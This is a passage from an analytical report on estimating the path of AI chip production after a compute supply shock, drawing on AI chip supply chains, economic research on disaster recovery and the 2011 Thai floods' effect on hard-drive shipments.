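# Using past chip and hard-drive supply shocks to estimate the shape of an AI compute shock

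## Why the shape of a compute shock matters, and what a reader needs to know about chips

Compute is the processing power used to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and a compute shock is a sudden loss in the supply of the chips that provide it. Most of the chip factories, or fabs, that matter for AI are in Taiwan, which has frequent earthquakes and a territorial dispute with China, so people who forecast AI progress sometimes ask what would happen if many of those fabs stopped working. The answer depends on how much production the world loses at first and on the shape of the shock, meaning the path production takes over the following years. One way to estimate that shape is to look at earlier supply shocks in chips and related goods, such as hard drives.

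Suppose a forecaster assumes that a large share of the world's advanced fabs goes out of use in 2028. The compute forecast stays the same up to that year, but two equally reasonable-sounding descriptions of what happens next produce very different forecasts. "Output falls by a third" means that production drops once and then grows at its old pace from the lower level (a level drop). "Two years of growth are lost" means that production stays flat for two years and then grows at its old pace again (a growth pause). The research group Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that pace held, and production in the year of the shock would otherwise have been 100, the two forecasts would be as follows.

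| Years after the shock | No shock | Output falls by a third | Two years of growth are lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 67 | 100 |
| 1 | 250 | 167 | 100 |
| 2 | 625 | 417 | 100 |
| 3 | 1,563 | 1,042 | 250 |

The level drop leaves production lower than the growth pause does on the first day, but much higher from the first year on. It puts production about five months behind the no-shock trend, the path it would have followed without the shock, and keeps it there. The growth pause puts production two years behind, and in the third year output is only 16% of the trend. The forecaster could also assume catch-up, in which rebuilt and additional fabs let production grow faster than before until it returns to the trend. In that case, the lasting loss is the chips that went unmade before production caught up.

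The industry's growth rate determines which of the two descriptions is worse. In an industry that grows 5% a year, two lost years leave output only about 9% below the trend, while a firm that loses a third of its output needs more than eight years at the old growth rate to recover. Forecasters therefore can't apply a percentage from the history of a slow-growing product directly to AI compute.

### From design to data centre

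Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD design most of the world's AI chips but do not manufacture them. They use a foundry, a company that makes chips for other firms. For AI chips, the foundry is nearly always TSMC (Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company).

Designing a new AI chip takes a year or longer, according to *How AI Chips Are Made* (Grunewald and Phenicie). The designers work from technical data that the foundry supplies for one process generation. A process generation, or node, is a set of manufacturing methods that a foundry develops and sells under a label such as "5 nanometre" or "3 nanometre". The label is now a trade name rather than a measurement, but a smaller number still means a newer process that packs more transistors into the same area. Foundries run several generations at once. In the third quarter of 2026, TSMC earned 33% of its wafer revenue from 3 nm, 28% from 5 nm,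 10% from 7 nm and 8% from 2 nm, according to *TSMC, 3분기 순이익 68.7% 증가…6분기 연속 사상 최대* (박, 2026). A design made for one foundry's process cannot be manufactured on another's, and getting a chip to work on a new process takes years, according to *TSMC Risk*, from the technology newsletter Stratechery.

The fab then makes the chips on wafers, thin discs of very pure silicon, usually 300 mm across. Machines lay a film of material on the wafer, coat it with a light-sensitive chemical and shine ultraviolet light through a patterned mask. Developing the chemical opens gaps in the coating, and etching removes the film beneath them. The fab repeats this for each layer, through hundreds of steps. Because it processes the whole wafer at once, it forms trillions of transistors together, but a speck of dust or a badly adjusted machine can also ruin many chips. The share of chips without defects is called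 the yield, and a fab with a poor yield may run at full speed and still deliver few working chips.

After fabrication, the wafer goes to a packaging plant, which cuts it into individual chips, tests them and seals the ones that work. AI chips need advanced packaging that places the processor beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory, a fast and expensive type of memory made by SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. The finished chips go into servers, and the servers go into data centres. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that a large American data centre takes about 24 months to go from project approval to running chips, and that the chips typically arrive at the end of construction. A halt in deliveries would therefore leave many nearly finished data centres without chips.

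AI chip production can grow only as fast as the scarcest of these inputs, and well-placed observers disagree about which one that is. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) describes high-bandwidth memory as perhaps the tightest constraint in late 2025. In early 2026, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told investors that his customers' customers had named TSMC's silicon as the bottleneck (quoted in Stratechery). If processors are the scarcest input, every lost processor wafer means a lost batch of AI chips, whereas if memory is the scarcest, losing the first few processor wafers reduces AI chip output by less.

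### Few firms, mostly in Taiwan

Leading-edge logic chips are processors made with the newest manufacturing processes, and they include AI chips. Mature chips are made with older processes and include the microcontrollers that run windows, brakes and engines in cars. Memory is a separate business with its own factories. Sources define "advanced" and "mature" differently. TSMC counts 7 nm and below as advanced, while the market research firm TrendForce counts 16 nm and below.

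Cost and time keep the number of leading-edge producers small. TSMC plans to spend between $60 billion and $64 billion on plant and equipment in 2026, and Wei said in the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that developing a new process, building the capacity and reaching volume production now takes five to seven years. Nearly all of a foundry's costs are investment, so an empty fab costs almost as much as a full one. Stratechery argues that this makes TSMC cautious about expansion, but that chip designers stay with it because moving to Samsung or Intel could set them back years and leave them with a failed product. Samsung and Intel are the only other sizeable leading-edge foundries. TrendForce forecast that TSMC would have 69% of the three firms' advanced capacity in the last quarter of 2025, Samsung 21% and Intel 10% (reproduced in Tung's *Taiwan at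 the Core*, 2026).

Taiwan has a little over 60% of the world's capacity to make advanced chips. Bloomberg Economics puts its share at 62% for the most advanced logic chips, based on 2024 capacity data. TrendForce shows Taiwan's share of advanced capacity falling from 68% in 2021 to 56% in 2030, which implies about 61% in 2026 if the decline is steady. Taiwan's share of AI chips must be higher, because the world total includes Intel's and Samsung's fabs, which make few of them. Epoch AI finds that nearly all leading-edge AI chips come from TSMC, mainly from its plants in Taiwan. According to Tung, Taiwan's representative in Singapore, more than 90% of TSMC's capacity was in Taiwan in late 2025, along with an even larger share of its advanced output. Tung has reason to stress the island's importance, but 62% is probably still too low an estimate of the share of AI chips that would be lost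 in a Taiwan disaster.

The main qualification is Arizona, where TSMC's first fab has made 4 nm chips in volume since late 2024, with yields that match those in Taiwan, according to TrendForce. TSMC reports quarterly revenue by process and type of customer, not by factory, so the American share for 2026 has to be inferred. Tung's figures imply that it is below 10% of the company's advanced capacity. AI chips are also moving from 4 nm to 3 nm, which Arizona does not yet make in volume. *台积电法说会* (张, 2026) reports that the second fab should start doing so in the third quarter of 2027, earlier than first planned. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reports that the third fab will receive its equipment from September 2027 and that the site for the fourth is being prepared. In early 2026, Arizona's chips still had to go back to Taiwan for packaging and testing, so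 the loss of Taiwan would have cut off their supply too.

Estimates of Arizona's future share of TSMC's advanced capacity differ partly because they cover different processes and dates. Taiwan's Ministry of Economic Affairs expected in January 2026 that the United States would hold about 15% in 2030. The economist Lien Hsien-ming, cited in IntelliNews' *Limited shift of TSMC’s advanced chips to US expected* (2026), expected less than 15% by 2029. TrendForce's estimate of about 30% covers only 2 nm and newer processes and assumes that TSMC has completed every project it has announced. In July 2026 TSMC added $100 billion to its American plans, bringing them to $265 billion and 12 facilities, according to the Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026). This addition may raise the first two estimates.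 TSMC is also building 13 fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan. If a shock came in the next few years, the loss would still occur in Taiwan.

### Flow and stock

A fab loss reduces the flow of compute, meaning the amount the industry produces in a quarter or a year, but not the stock of chips already installed and working. AI developers train and run their systems on the stock, so flow and stock need to be forecast separately.

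Epoch AI's *AI chips* page tracks the flow, measured as the computing power of the chips sold each quarter. The growth rate of about 2.5-fold a year, or a doubling every nine months, comes from this series. Growth was much faster in 2023, at roughly sixfold, when Nvidia's H100 chip came to market after the release of ChatGPT. The data show signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but Epoch AI cautions that these are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations.

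Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* reported that the stock had passed the equivalent of 15 million H100s. According to Epoch AI, the stock has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, but that average includes the surge of 2023. If the flow keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock will eventually grow at the same rate.

At that rate about 60% of the stock is always less than a year old, and this youth makes AI compute unusually sensitive to an interruption. Take a stock of 100 that would grow to 250 within a year. If production stops altogether, the stock stays at 100, which is 60% below the trend. If production falls by a third, the stock reaches 200, or 20% below. (Both sums ignore chips that wear out or that their owners retire. Developers go on training frontier models with a leading chip for a median of 3.9 years after its release, Epoch AI found, so over a single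 year the omission is small.)

The same loss would cause a longer delay later if growth slows. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, written for a scenario about Europe's place in AI, projects that AI data-centre capacity will grow from about 30 gigawatts at the beginning of 2026 to about 370 by 2031. Annual growth falls from around 2.2-fold to 1.25-fold in this forecast, mainly because the machines that print the finest patterns on chips are in short supply. If production grew only 1.25-fold a year, losing a third of it would cause a delay of about 22 months instead of five. These growth rates are not strictly comparable with those in H100-equivalents, because gigawatts measure electricity use and chips do more calculations per watt each year.

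### Compute in an AI timeline model

An AI timeline model estimates when AI will reach a given level of ability, such as being able to do the work of AI researchers. The modeller projects the inputs to AI progress, chiefly compute, research labour and better algorithms, assumes how ability depends on them, and derives either a single date or a range of dates with probabilities. To include a compute shock, the modeller lowers the projection for compute.

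AI developers need compute to train larger models, run the experiments that lead to better algorithms, and operate the finished systems. An Epoch AI analysis, which Grunewald and Phenicie cite, attributes about 40% of the growth in training compute to more chips and 27% to better chips, both of which depend directly on fabs, and the other 33% to longer training runs.

One such input is AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, published in April 2025 as part of a scenario of rapid AI progress. It projects that the world's stock of AI compute will grow 2.25-fold a year, from 10 million H100-equivalents to 100 million by the end of 2027, and splits the annual growth into a factor of 1.35 for more efficient chips and 1.65 for greater production. The split helps in estimating the shape of a shock because losing fabs cuts chip production at once, but designers could keep improving chips, provided that the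 surviving fabs can make the new designs. A pause in the growth of chip numbers is therefore milder than a pause in the growth of compute.

The leading developers' compute can also grow at a different rate from the world total. Epoch AI points out that much of the world's AI compute is outside the top laboratories, and that OpenAI and Anthropic have been growing theirs faster than the total. While much of the compute remains elsewhere, they could soften a shock by buying capacity away from other users. Once they hold most of the total, their growth will follow production much more closely.

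### Why forecasters turn to past shocks

No country or company has ever lost a whole cluster of leading-edge fabs. A forecaster can use Taiwan's share of production to estimate the depth of the first drop but not the path after it, so evidence about the path has to come from events that were milder or that affected other products. Most of that evidence comes from three cases. In March 2011, the great earthquake off north-eastern Japan damaged a fab belonging to Renesas, a major supplier of microcontrollers to carmakers. That autumn, floods in Thailand swamped factories that made hard drives and their parts. From 2020 to 2022, buyers in many industries could not get the chips they had ordered, more because of a swing in demand than because fabs were destroyed.

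## Defining the possible shapes and telling them apart in data

Hard drives, car microcontrollers and AI chips grow at very different rates, so a forecaster can apply a shape from one product to another only if the shape's definition works at any growth rate.

### The four shapes

Suppose an industry's output multiplies by a factor m each year, so m is 1.25 for an industry that grows 25% a year and 2.2 for one that grows 2.2-fold. If output was 1 just before the shock, the no-shock trend t years later is m^t. The shortfall is the gap between actual output and that trend, as a share of the trend.

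| Shape | Output after t years | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Level drop: a share d of output disappears, then growth continues at the old rate | (1 − d) × m^t | d, constant |
| Growth pause: output stays flat for p years, then grows at the old rate | 1 until year p, then m^(t − p) | rises to 1 − m^(−p), then constant |
| Catch-up: a share d disappears, then output grows by a larger factor c | (1 − d) × c^t until it meets the trend, then m^t | shrinks from d to zero |
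| Slower growth: the yearly factor falls from m to s for good | s^t | 1 − (s/m)^t, always widening |

The shapes are easiest to see on a graph with a logarithmic vertical axis, where each doubling takes up the same height. The no-shock trend is then a straight line. A level drop is a parallel line lower down, and a growth pause is a flat stretch followed by a parallel line. Catch-up is a steeper line that rejoins the trend, while slower growth is a shallower line that falls further below the trend over time. On an ordinary axis, a fast-growing series that has permanently fallen to half its trend soon climbs so steeply that it looks like a strong recovery.

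Slower growth is easy to underestimate in the early data. If growth falls from 2.2-fold to 1.8-fold a year, output is only 18% below the trend after one year but 63% below it after five.

Actual shocks often combine several shapes. Output may halve, stay flat for six months while owners repair their factories, and then recover part of the loss before growth returns to its old rate. The result is a level drop of size d, the share of output still missing when the old growth rate returns. The fall in the first quarter is usually larger than d, so using it as d would overstate the lasting loss.

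Climate economists draw a similar distinction but can use the word "level" differently. *Globally unequal effect of extreme heat on economic growth* describes economies as catching up after heat that affects income levels but not growth. An effect on "levels" in that sense is temporary, whereas a level drop as defined above lasts.

### Three things that people call recovery

An industry may regain its pre-shock level, regain its trend, or make up the units it failed to produce. When growth is fast, these recoveries can be years apart.

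Suppose output halves in an industry that grows 2.2-fold a year, then resumes growing at the old rate. It passes its pre-shock level within eleven months, and a newspaper could accurately report that production had returned to that level. But the trend without the shock has more than doubled by then, so output is still half of what it would have been, and it stays at half.

Commentators have mixed up these two baselines even for a well-studied disaster, the earthquake that struck the Japanese port city of Kobe in January 1995. *What happened to Kobe?* (duPont and Noy, 2013) quotes two articles from March 2011 on how far manufacturing had recovered after fifteen months. The New Yorker put it at 98% of where it would have been without the earthquake, and the New York Times at 98% of its pre-earthquake level. The two statements are nearly the same in an economy that hardly grows, but in an industry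 that grows 2.2-fold a year, 98% of the pre-shock level after fifteen months would be 37% of the trend.

To make up the lost units, output has to exceed the trend for a while, not just return to it. Suppose the industry that lost half its output grows 3.1-fold a year instead of 2.2-fold, and so regains the trend after two years. By then, it has lost about a year's worth of output at the pre-shock rate. If nobody retires old units, that gap is 17% of the stock when output regains the trend, but only 8% a year later, because the stock has grown so much. In a fast-growing industry, the units lost before a full catch-up therefore soon matter very little, whereas the effect of a level drop does not fade.

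### Turning a lost share into lost years

Forecasts of AI progress are mostly about dates, so a lasting shortfall has to become a delay. Suppose that output has lost a share d for good and has resumed its old growth. If it is running D years late, output today equals what the trend showed D years ago:

(1 − d) × m^t = m^(t − D)

Dividing both sides by m^t gives 1 − d = m^(−D). Taking natural logarithms (ln) then gives the delay:

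D = −ln(1 − d) / ln(m)

Losing half of output therefore sets output back by exactly one doubling time, and losing three quarters sets it back by two. Replacing m with c/m in the same formula gives how many years catch-up takes.

The table applies the conversion to three growth rates from Europe 2031, which puts the growth of installed AI compute at 3.4-fold a year historically, about 2.2-fold today and 1.25-fold by 2031. These rates are for the stock of compute, but under steady growth the flow of new compute grows at the same rate. The smallest loss in the table, 29%, is roughly equal to the fall in hard-drive shipments in the quarter of the Thai floods.

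| Lasting loss of output | Delay at m = 3.4 | Delay at m = 2.2 | Delay at m = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29% | 0.3 years | 0.4 years | 1.5 years |
| 50% | 0.6 years | 0.9 years | 3.1 years |
| 90% | 1.9 years | 2.9 years | 10.3 years |

Economists make the same conversion for whole countries. Hsiang and Jina (2014), in *The Causal Effect of Environmental Catastrophe on Long-Run Economic Growth*, estimate that a severe cyclone year lowers income per person by 7.4% two decades later, and equate this with 3.7 years of average development. The delay is long because the average country in their data grows by only about 2% a year. In an industry that grows 2.2-fold a year, a lasting loss of 7.4% equals about five weeks of growth.

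The formula assumes that growth was constant over the whole period of the delay. If growth has been slowing, the forecaster should instead look up when the trend was at the current level of output. For example, a 90% loss in 2031 would leave 37 of the 370 gigawatts that Europe 2031 projects, which is a little more than the world had at the start of 2026. The delay would be around five years, not the ten in the bottom right-hand cell of the table, because most of the lost growth came from years when compute was growing faster than 1.25-fold a year.

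The conversion also works in reverse. A pause of p years leaves output at m^(−p) of the trend, so a two-year pause at 2.2-fold annual growth leaves it at 21%. After the pause, the series looks the same as one that had a level drop of 79%. Both a level drop and a growth pause end on a path below the trend and parallel to it, and they differ in only two ways.

A two-year pause in growth and a 79% drop in output differ during the transition. Over the first two years, the industry that pauses makes two years' worth of pre-shock output, while the industry that drops by 79% and then keeps growing makes only about one year's worth. When the growth rate is uncertain, it also matters whether the forecaster fixes the size of the shock as a share of output or as a number of years. If annual growth turns out to be 1.25-fold instead of 2.2-fold, the two-year pause still delays output by two years but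 lowers it by only 36% relative to the no-shock trend. The 79% drop still lowers output by 79%, but the delay becomes seven years.

The choice of measure should therefore depend on what caused the loss. If a disaster destroys a fixed share of the factories and the others go on expanding as before, it is natural to measure the loss as a share. If the whole industry has to wait for something, such as replacement machines that take two years to build, it is better to measure the loss in years.

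### What happens to the stock

The formulas so far describe the flow of new chips. For the stock, assume that it had been growing by the factor m each year and that nobody retires old chips. If a share d of production disappears for good, the stock keeps growing, but more slowly, and after t years its shortfall is

d × (1 − m^(−t))

If production stays at half its trend and the stock would otherwise grow 2.2-fold a year, the stock is 27% below its trend after one year, 40% after two and 45% after three. The gap approaches the 50% shortfall in production but never reaches it.

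If production stops altogether and no chips are retired, the stock stops growing. After two years it is at 21% of its trend level, as in any two-year pause. If owners also scrap 10% of their chips a year, the stock shrinks to 81% of its starting size over the same two years.

The stock's path after the restart depends on how production recovers. If production returns immediately to its trend, the missing chips become a shrinking share of the total, and if no chips are retired, the stock is at 84% of its trend two years after the restart. If production restarts at its pre-shock rate and grows from there, the stock stays two years behind its trend.

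"A two-year pause" is therefore ambiguous unless the forecaster says what is pausing. A pause in the stock requires production to stop, which leaves the stock at 21% of its trend after two years. If only the growth of production pauses, factories keep making chips at a steady rate, and the stock is at 53% of its trend after two years.

### What economists have found after disasters and crises

Economists have argued about the same shapes for decades, mostly using national income after storms, wars and banking crises. Hsiang and Jina sort the predictions into four hypotheses. Under "recovery to trend", labour and machines are scarce in the damaged area and earn more there, which draws in people and money until output catches up. Under "no recovery", growth resumes but output stays below its old trend, which is a level drop. In the other two, output ends above the old trend. "Creative destruction"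 holds that rebuilding and new ideas speed up growth, and "build back better" holds that output falls at first but gains later because modern equipment replaces old.

Reconstruction is one plausible mechanism for a rebound. *Better insurance could effectively mitigate the increase in economic growth losses* models an economy in which replacing destroyed buildings and machines earns more than investing in new technology. Recovery starts with a burst of reconstruction, then slowly approaches the growth path the economy would have followed without the damage. The model also allows for a cap on reconstruction, because trained workers and building materials may be scarce, and this cap slows the recovery. Chip production could face a similar limit if many owners ordered replacement machines from the same few suppliers.

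To test the four hypotheses, Hsiang and Jina reconstructed the winds of more than 6,700 cyclones between 1950 and 2008 and compared each country's growth before and after exposure. They used wind speed rather than governments' damage reports because those reports depend on a country's politics and wealth, which also affect growth. They found that income per person slipped further below its trend for about fifteen years after a cyclone, then grew at its normal rate from the lower level, with no rebound within twenty years. Rich and poor countries followed the same pattern.

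In these results, the shape is a drop in the level of income that takes fifteen years to complete. During that time it looks like slightly slower growth, because a 7.4% loss spread over fifteen years lowers annual growth by only about half a percentage point. Hsiang and Jina point out that a casual observer of the income figures would probably miss it.

Banking crises also seem to leave lasting losses. In *Growth Dynamics*, Cerra and Saxena (2008) found that across a large set of countries, output did not rebound significantly after financial crises but partly rebounded after civil wars. Two replies tested how much these results depended on method.

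Mueller (2012), in a comment also titled *Growth Dynamics*, objected to how Cerra and Saxena had coded civil wars. With the coding corrected, the average civil war reduces output by 18%, more than any other crisis in their study. Hsiang and Jina, citing Cerra and Saxena's original work, list a loss of 3% ten years after a civil war. The two figures may describe different points on the path, but the gap is wide enough to show how much the coding of an event can matter.

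Teulings and Zubanov (2013), in *Is economic recovery a myth?*, questioned the usual statistical method, which estimates how each year's growth depends on the years before it and then chains these estimates into a long path. A small error in the model can grow along that path. They instead estimated the loss separately for each number of years after the crisis, and corrected a bias in that method. For 99 countries between 1974 and 2001, an average banking crisis left output just under 10% lower after ten years, with little sign of recovery. The finding about banking crises therefore held under both methods. An earlier version of the paper found no recovery within seven years, and later signs of recovery that were not statistically significant.

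The 2008 financial crisis fits the pattern. Output in advanced economies stayed far below its earlier trend for over a decade afterward, according to *Hysteresis and Business Cycles*, a review by Cerra, Fatás and Saxena (2023).

Wars have a different shape. In *The Price of War*, Federle, Meier and colleagues (2026) used data for 60 countries since 1870 and found that when a war of average intensity takes place in a country, output there falls to nearly 10% below its pre-war trend after about four years. It is still about 5% below after eight years, and takes about twelve to recover fully. This is very slow catch-up, given that the median war in the data lasts two years. Output also falls by about 2% in countries that had imported heavily from the war zone.

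Other shocks fade much sooner. *Globally unequal effect of extreme heat on economic growth* finds that the effect of a heatwave grows in the first year afterward and is indistinguishable from zero by the second or third. According to duPont and Noy, studies of the bombing of Japan and Vietnam also found no long-term effect on where economic activity took place, although a study of Germany found a lasting effect on the sizes of cities.

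This literature gives a forecaster reason to doubt that production will return to trend on its own within a year or two, since several kinds of shock left losses that lasted a decade or more. It does not supply a default shape for a compute shock, however. A single industry may do better than a country because it can draw money and workers from the rest of the economy. But the countries in these studies grew by a few per cent a year, and catching up took only a little extra growth. An industry whose output already more than doubles each year has to grow even faster to catch up, and with some of its factories missing.

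### Measuring the shape of a past shock

To measure the shape of a past shock, a forecaster has to choose a series, estimate the trend it would have followed without the shock, check for earlier changes in growth, separate the effects of supply from those of demand, and follow the series for long enough.

The same event can have different shapes in different data series. Unit sales measure how many products reached buyers, but not how much those products improved. If the number of hard drives sold recovers but each drive holds less than it would have without the shock, the storage available to buyers is still below trend. Revenue can rise even during a shortage. If unit sales fall by 30% and prices rise by 50%, revenue goes up by 5%.

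A quality-adjusted price, such as the price of a gigabyte of storage or of a given amount of computation, is the measure that most closely tracks how much buyers can afford. This price normally falls over time, so a forecaster can convert a rise above its trend into a delay, in the same way as a shortfall in output. If the price usually falls 30% a year and is now 40% above its trend, buyers are paying the trend price from eleven months earlier.

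Capacity can also mislead, because factories may make less than they could. duPont and Noy report that Kobe's port was back to 98% of its capacity by March 1997, but the number of cargo ships it handled never rose above 87.7% of the pre-earthquake level up to 2009. They caution that such before-and-after comparisons cannot show how much of the decline the earthquake caused.

*State capacity and vulnerability to natural disasters* (2021) explains that national income counts the work of repairing buildings and machines but not the loss of the ones destroyed. A country can therefore appear to profit from a disaster. Treating a surge in spending on new fabs as a recovery in chip production would be the same mistake.

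The series also has to cover the right area. duPont and Noy's review of earlier research found little sign that even catastrophic disasters do lasting damage to national economies, but several studies had found lasting local damage. When one plant stops, rivals with spare capacity may replace some of its output, so the industry total may fall by less than the plant's output does. The world total matters most for a compute shock. Data from a single damaged factory can show how fast it was repaired, but not how much supply buyers lost.

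The no-shock trend should come from data that end before the event. If the analyst fits a line through the whole period, the bad years pull the line down and the analyst underestimates the loss. A trend fitted only to earlier data is still uncertain, and the uncertainty grows with time. Suppose an industry would have grown 1.3-fold a year but the analyst assumes 1.4-fold. After three years, the analyst will find a shortfall of 20% even if there was no shock. Reporting results for two or three plausible trends is therefore safer than reporting only one.

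Extending the old trend is sometimes wrong. Japan had entered a long slump a few years before the Kobe earthquake, so the region would probably have left its earlier trend even without the earthquake. duPont and Noy therefore used a method called synthetic control. They built a "synthetic" Kobe from a weighted average of other Japanese regions, choosing the weights so that the average matched the Kobe region's economy over the twenty years before the earthquake. They left out neighbouring Osaka because the earthquake had affected it too.

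The weighted average then gave an estimate of how the region might have developed through the slump without the disaster. By 2008, actual output per person was 12% lower than this estimate. A follow-up paper, *The Long-Run Socio-Economic Consequences of a Large Disaster* (duPont, Noy and colleagues, 2015), found that average incomes stayed below the estimate for more than fifteen years. The method works only if some regions escaped the shock. It is harder to use for chips and hard drives, because they sell on a world market and a shortage raises prices for everyone.

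Even when a trend fits the earlier data well, growth may have changed shortly before the shock, and an analyst who misses the change will attribute it to the shock. This mistake is easy to make with AI compute. If growth slows from 3.4-fold to 2.2-fold a year and the analyst extends the older rate, compute will appear 35% below trend after one year, even without a shock.

Federle and colleagues checked their data on wars for this kind of problem. Output and prices showed no unusual movement before wars between states. Growth was already slowing and inflation was rising before civil and colonial wars, however, so some of the weakness may have been a cause of the fighting rather than a result. Cerra and Saxena found that people had been too optimistic about growth before financial crises, and a trend based on such expectations would make the loss look larger than it was.

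An analyst needs prices as well as quantities to tell a loss of supply from a loss of demand. When factories stop, buyers compete for what is left, so quantities fall and prices rise. When buyers lose interest, both fall. Federle and colleagues apply this test to war and find that output drops by almost 10% while consumer prices end up about 20% above their trend, which points to a loss of supply. The test also works for the recovery, since if output stays low years later but prices have returned to their trend or fallen below it, weak demand is a more likely cause than lost factories. An analyst who looks only at quantities may mistake a product that customers have abandoned for one that the industry can no longer make. A shortage doesn't prove a loss of supply either, because a surge in demand can cause one even while factories are making more than before.

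The last step is to wait, because the early data fit several shapes. In the table, output grows 2.2-fold a year without a shock, and every path with a shock has the same output after one year.

| Years after the shock | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shock | 100 | 220 | 484 | 1,065 |
| Level drop of 55% | 45 | 100 | 220 | 484 |
| Two-year growth pause | 100 | 100 | 100 | 220 |
| Catch-up by year 3 | 31 | 100 | 326 | 1,065 |
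| Drop, then 1.6-fold growth | 63 | 100 | 160 | 256 |

The paths separate quickly in the second year, except for the pause and the drop with slower growth, which are still close together in the third. By then their growth rates differ, with output growing 2.2-fold again after the pause but only 1.6-fold on the slower path. It therefore helps to look at the latest growth rate as well as the latest shortfall.

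An analyst who stops measuring too soon can get even the direction of the effect wrong. *When does a disaster become a systemic event?* (2018) simulates a flood severe enough to occur only about once in 250 years. National output first falls well below the path without a flood, but reconstruction lifts it above that path by the second year, when an analyst would conclude that the economy had gained. The boom then overshoots, and by the seventh year output is about half a percentage point below the path, before it settles close to it. In the war data, an analyst who stopped after four years would see only a deep loss and miss the return to trend, which took another eight.

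Waiting has a drawback too, because it gives other events time to affect the same series. In 2012 work summarised by duPont and Noy, Cavallo and colleagues found no lasting effect of even catastrophic disasters on national income, except where political upheaval followed. Their main example is Iran, where an earthquake in 1978 came just before the 1979 revolution and the war with Iraq that began in 1980. Iran's economy fell behind its earlier path, but nobody could isolate the earthquake's effect by looking at the country's income ten years later.

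## Hard drives after the 2011 Thai floods: shipments came back, cheap storage did not

In October 2011, floods hit industrial estates near Bangkok where several companies assembled hard drives. Thailand made about 40% of the world's supply, and most drives went into PCs. Flooded factories were producing again within months, but the price a large buyer paid per gigabyte took two years to return to its level just before the floods. The number of drives, their total capacity and the price per gigabyte changed in different ways, and the floods explain only part of each change.

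### What the floods stopped

Western Digital, then the largest hard-drive maker, stopped all its Thai production in the week of 10 October. From 15 October, about six feet of water covered its plant at Bang Pa-in. According to a company statement in Evertiq's *Thailand floods cost Western Digital over $200 million* (2011), the industrial estate was dry by 17 November and assembly restarted in one building on 30 November, a week ahead of plan. The company's other site, at Navanakorn, was still under two feet of water.

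Parts production took longer to recover than drive assembly. Western Digital's Thai plants also made sliders, the components that carry a drive's magnetic heads over the disc, and supplied most of the heads the company needed. The company removed the submerged slider machines for cleaning and repair, resumed slider production in early 2012 and opened a second slider line in Malaysia. Western Digital's annual report, *Form 10-K* (2012), reports that drives with Malaysian sliders reached customers in the second quarter. The floods cost the company a net $214 million that financial year, less than 2% of its $12.5 billion revenue.

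Published estimates of the share of world production hit by the floods range from about 25% to 45%, mainly because they measure different things. The market research firm IDC estimated that Thailand made about 40% of the world's hard drives in the first half of 2011, and that flooding directly disrupted about 25% or more of world production. Western Digital's figure of 45% covers all the assembly capacity that closed between mid-October and February. It probably includes plants that stayed dry but lacked power, road access or parts, since IDC had mentioned stoppages from power cuts and poor access in StorageNewsletter's *HDD Industry Will Run Close to Normal Only in Second Half* (2011). David Rosenthal, a computer scientist who studies long-term data storage costs, wrote on DSHR's Blog that the floods destroyed 40% of the world's capacity. His figure is roughly Thailand's whole share, including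 plants that the water never reached.

World shipments fell by 30%, from 175.2 million drives in the third quarter of 2011 to 123.3 million in the fourth. A forecaster who had used Thailand's 40% share as the size of the shock would have overstated the first quarter's loss by a third. (The quarter did include about ten days of normal production.)

Losses varied widely between companies. Western Digital's shipments fell 51%, from 57.8 to 28.5 million, while Seagate's fell only 8%, from 50.8 to 46.9 million, according to Evertiq's *Thailand Flooding helps Seagate move into first place*. Seagate's Thai factory stood on high ground. Hitachi's drive business shipped 46% fewer drives (Maleval, 2012, *Hitachi GST*), although IDC listed it among the companies the floods affected only indirectly. A parts shortage is the likely reason, because the floods also closed most of the industry's supply chain.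 All five major makers shipped less than in the previous quarter, so none of them made up for Western Digital's lost shipments.

The makers also decided which customers faced shortages. Drives for data centres made up 7–8% of output but earned higher margins, and IDC expected manufacturers to restore supply of these drives first. Western Digital estimated that the industry's shipments to this market rose 17% in 2011, while shipments of drives for desktop PCs fell 13%.

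### Shipments against forecasts

Many of the figures in circulation for 2012 are forecasts. StorageNewsletter's *HDD High Prices and Short Supplies Lingering* reports one that the market research firm IHS iSuppli published in February of that year. The firm's later counts of actual industry shipments appear in StorageNewsletter's *1/WD* and *HDD Market Dips in 4Q12 as PC Demand Falters* (2013).

| Quarter | Drives shipped (millions) | February 2012 forecast (millions) | Shortfall against trend | Average price per drive |
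|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2011 | 175.2 | – | – | $51 |
| Q4 2011 | 123.3 | – | 30% | $66 |
| Q1 2012 | 145.1 | 140 | 12% | $66 |
| Q2 2012 | 157.0 | 160 | 9% | $66 |
| Q3 2012 | 139.2 | 178 | 23% | $63 |
| Q4 2012 | 135.8 | 185 | 25% | $62 |

The trend in this table is rough. The flood-quarter figure is 175 million drives, the middle of Western Digital's estimate of demand. The 2012 figures assume 3% growth on the same quarter a year earlier, again using 175 million for the flood quarter. Growth was about that slow before the floods. Shipments in the first three quarters of 2011 averaged 3% more than in a typical quarter of 2010, and the first two quarters came to 160.5 and 167.1 million drives, according to Evertiq's *HDD shipments rise 4% in 2Q* (2011). Prices from the second quarter of 2012 onward are revenue divided by units.

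IHS accurately forecast hard-drive shipments while the factories were being repaired. It expected 300 million drives to ship in the first half of 2012, and the industry shipped 302 million. Seagate's December 2011 forecast of 158 million for the second quarter of 2012, reported by Circuits Assembly, was also close. For the second half of the year, IHS expected 363 million, including a surge as the industry made up for the shortage, but only 275 million shipped.

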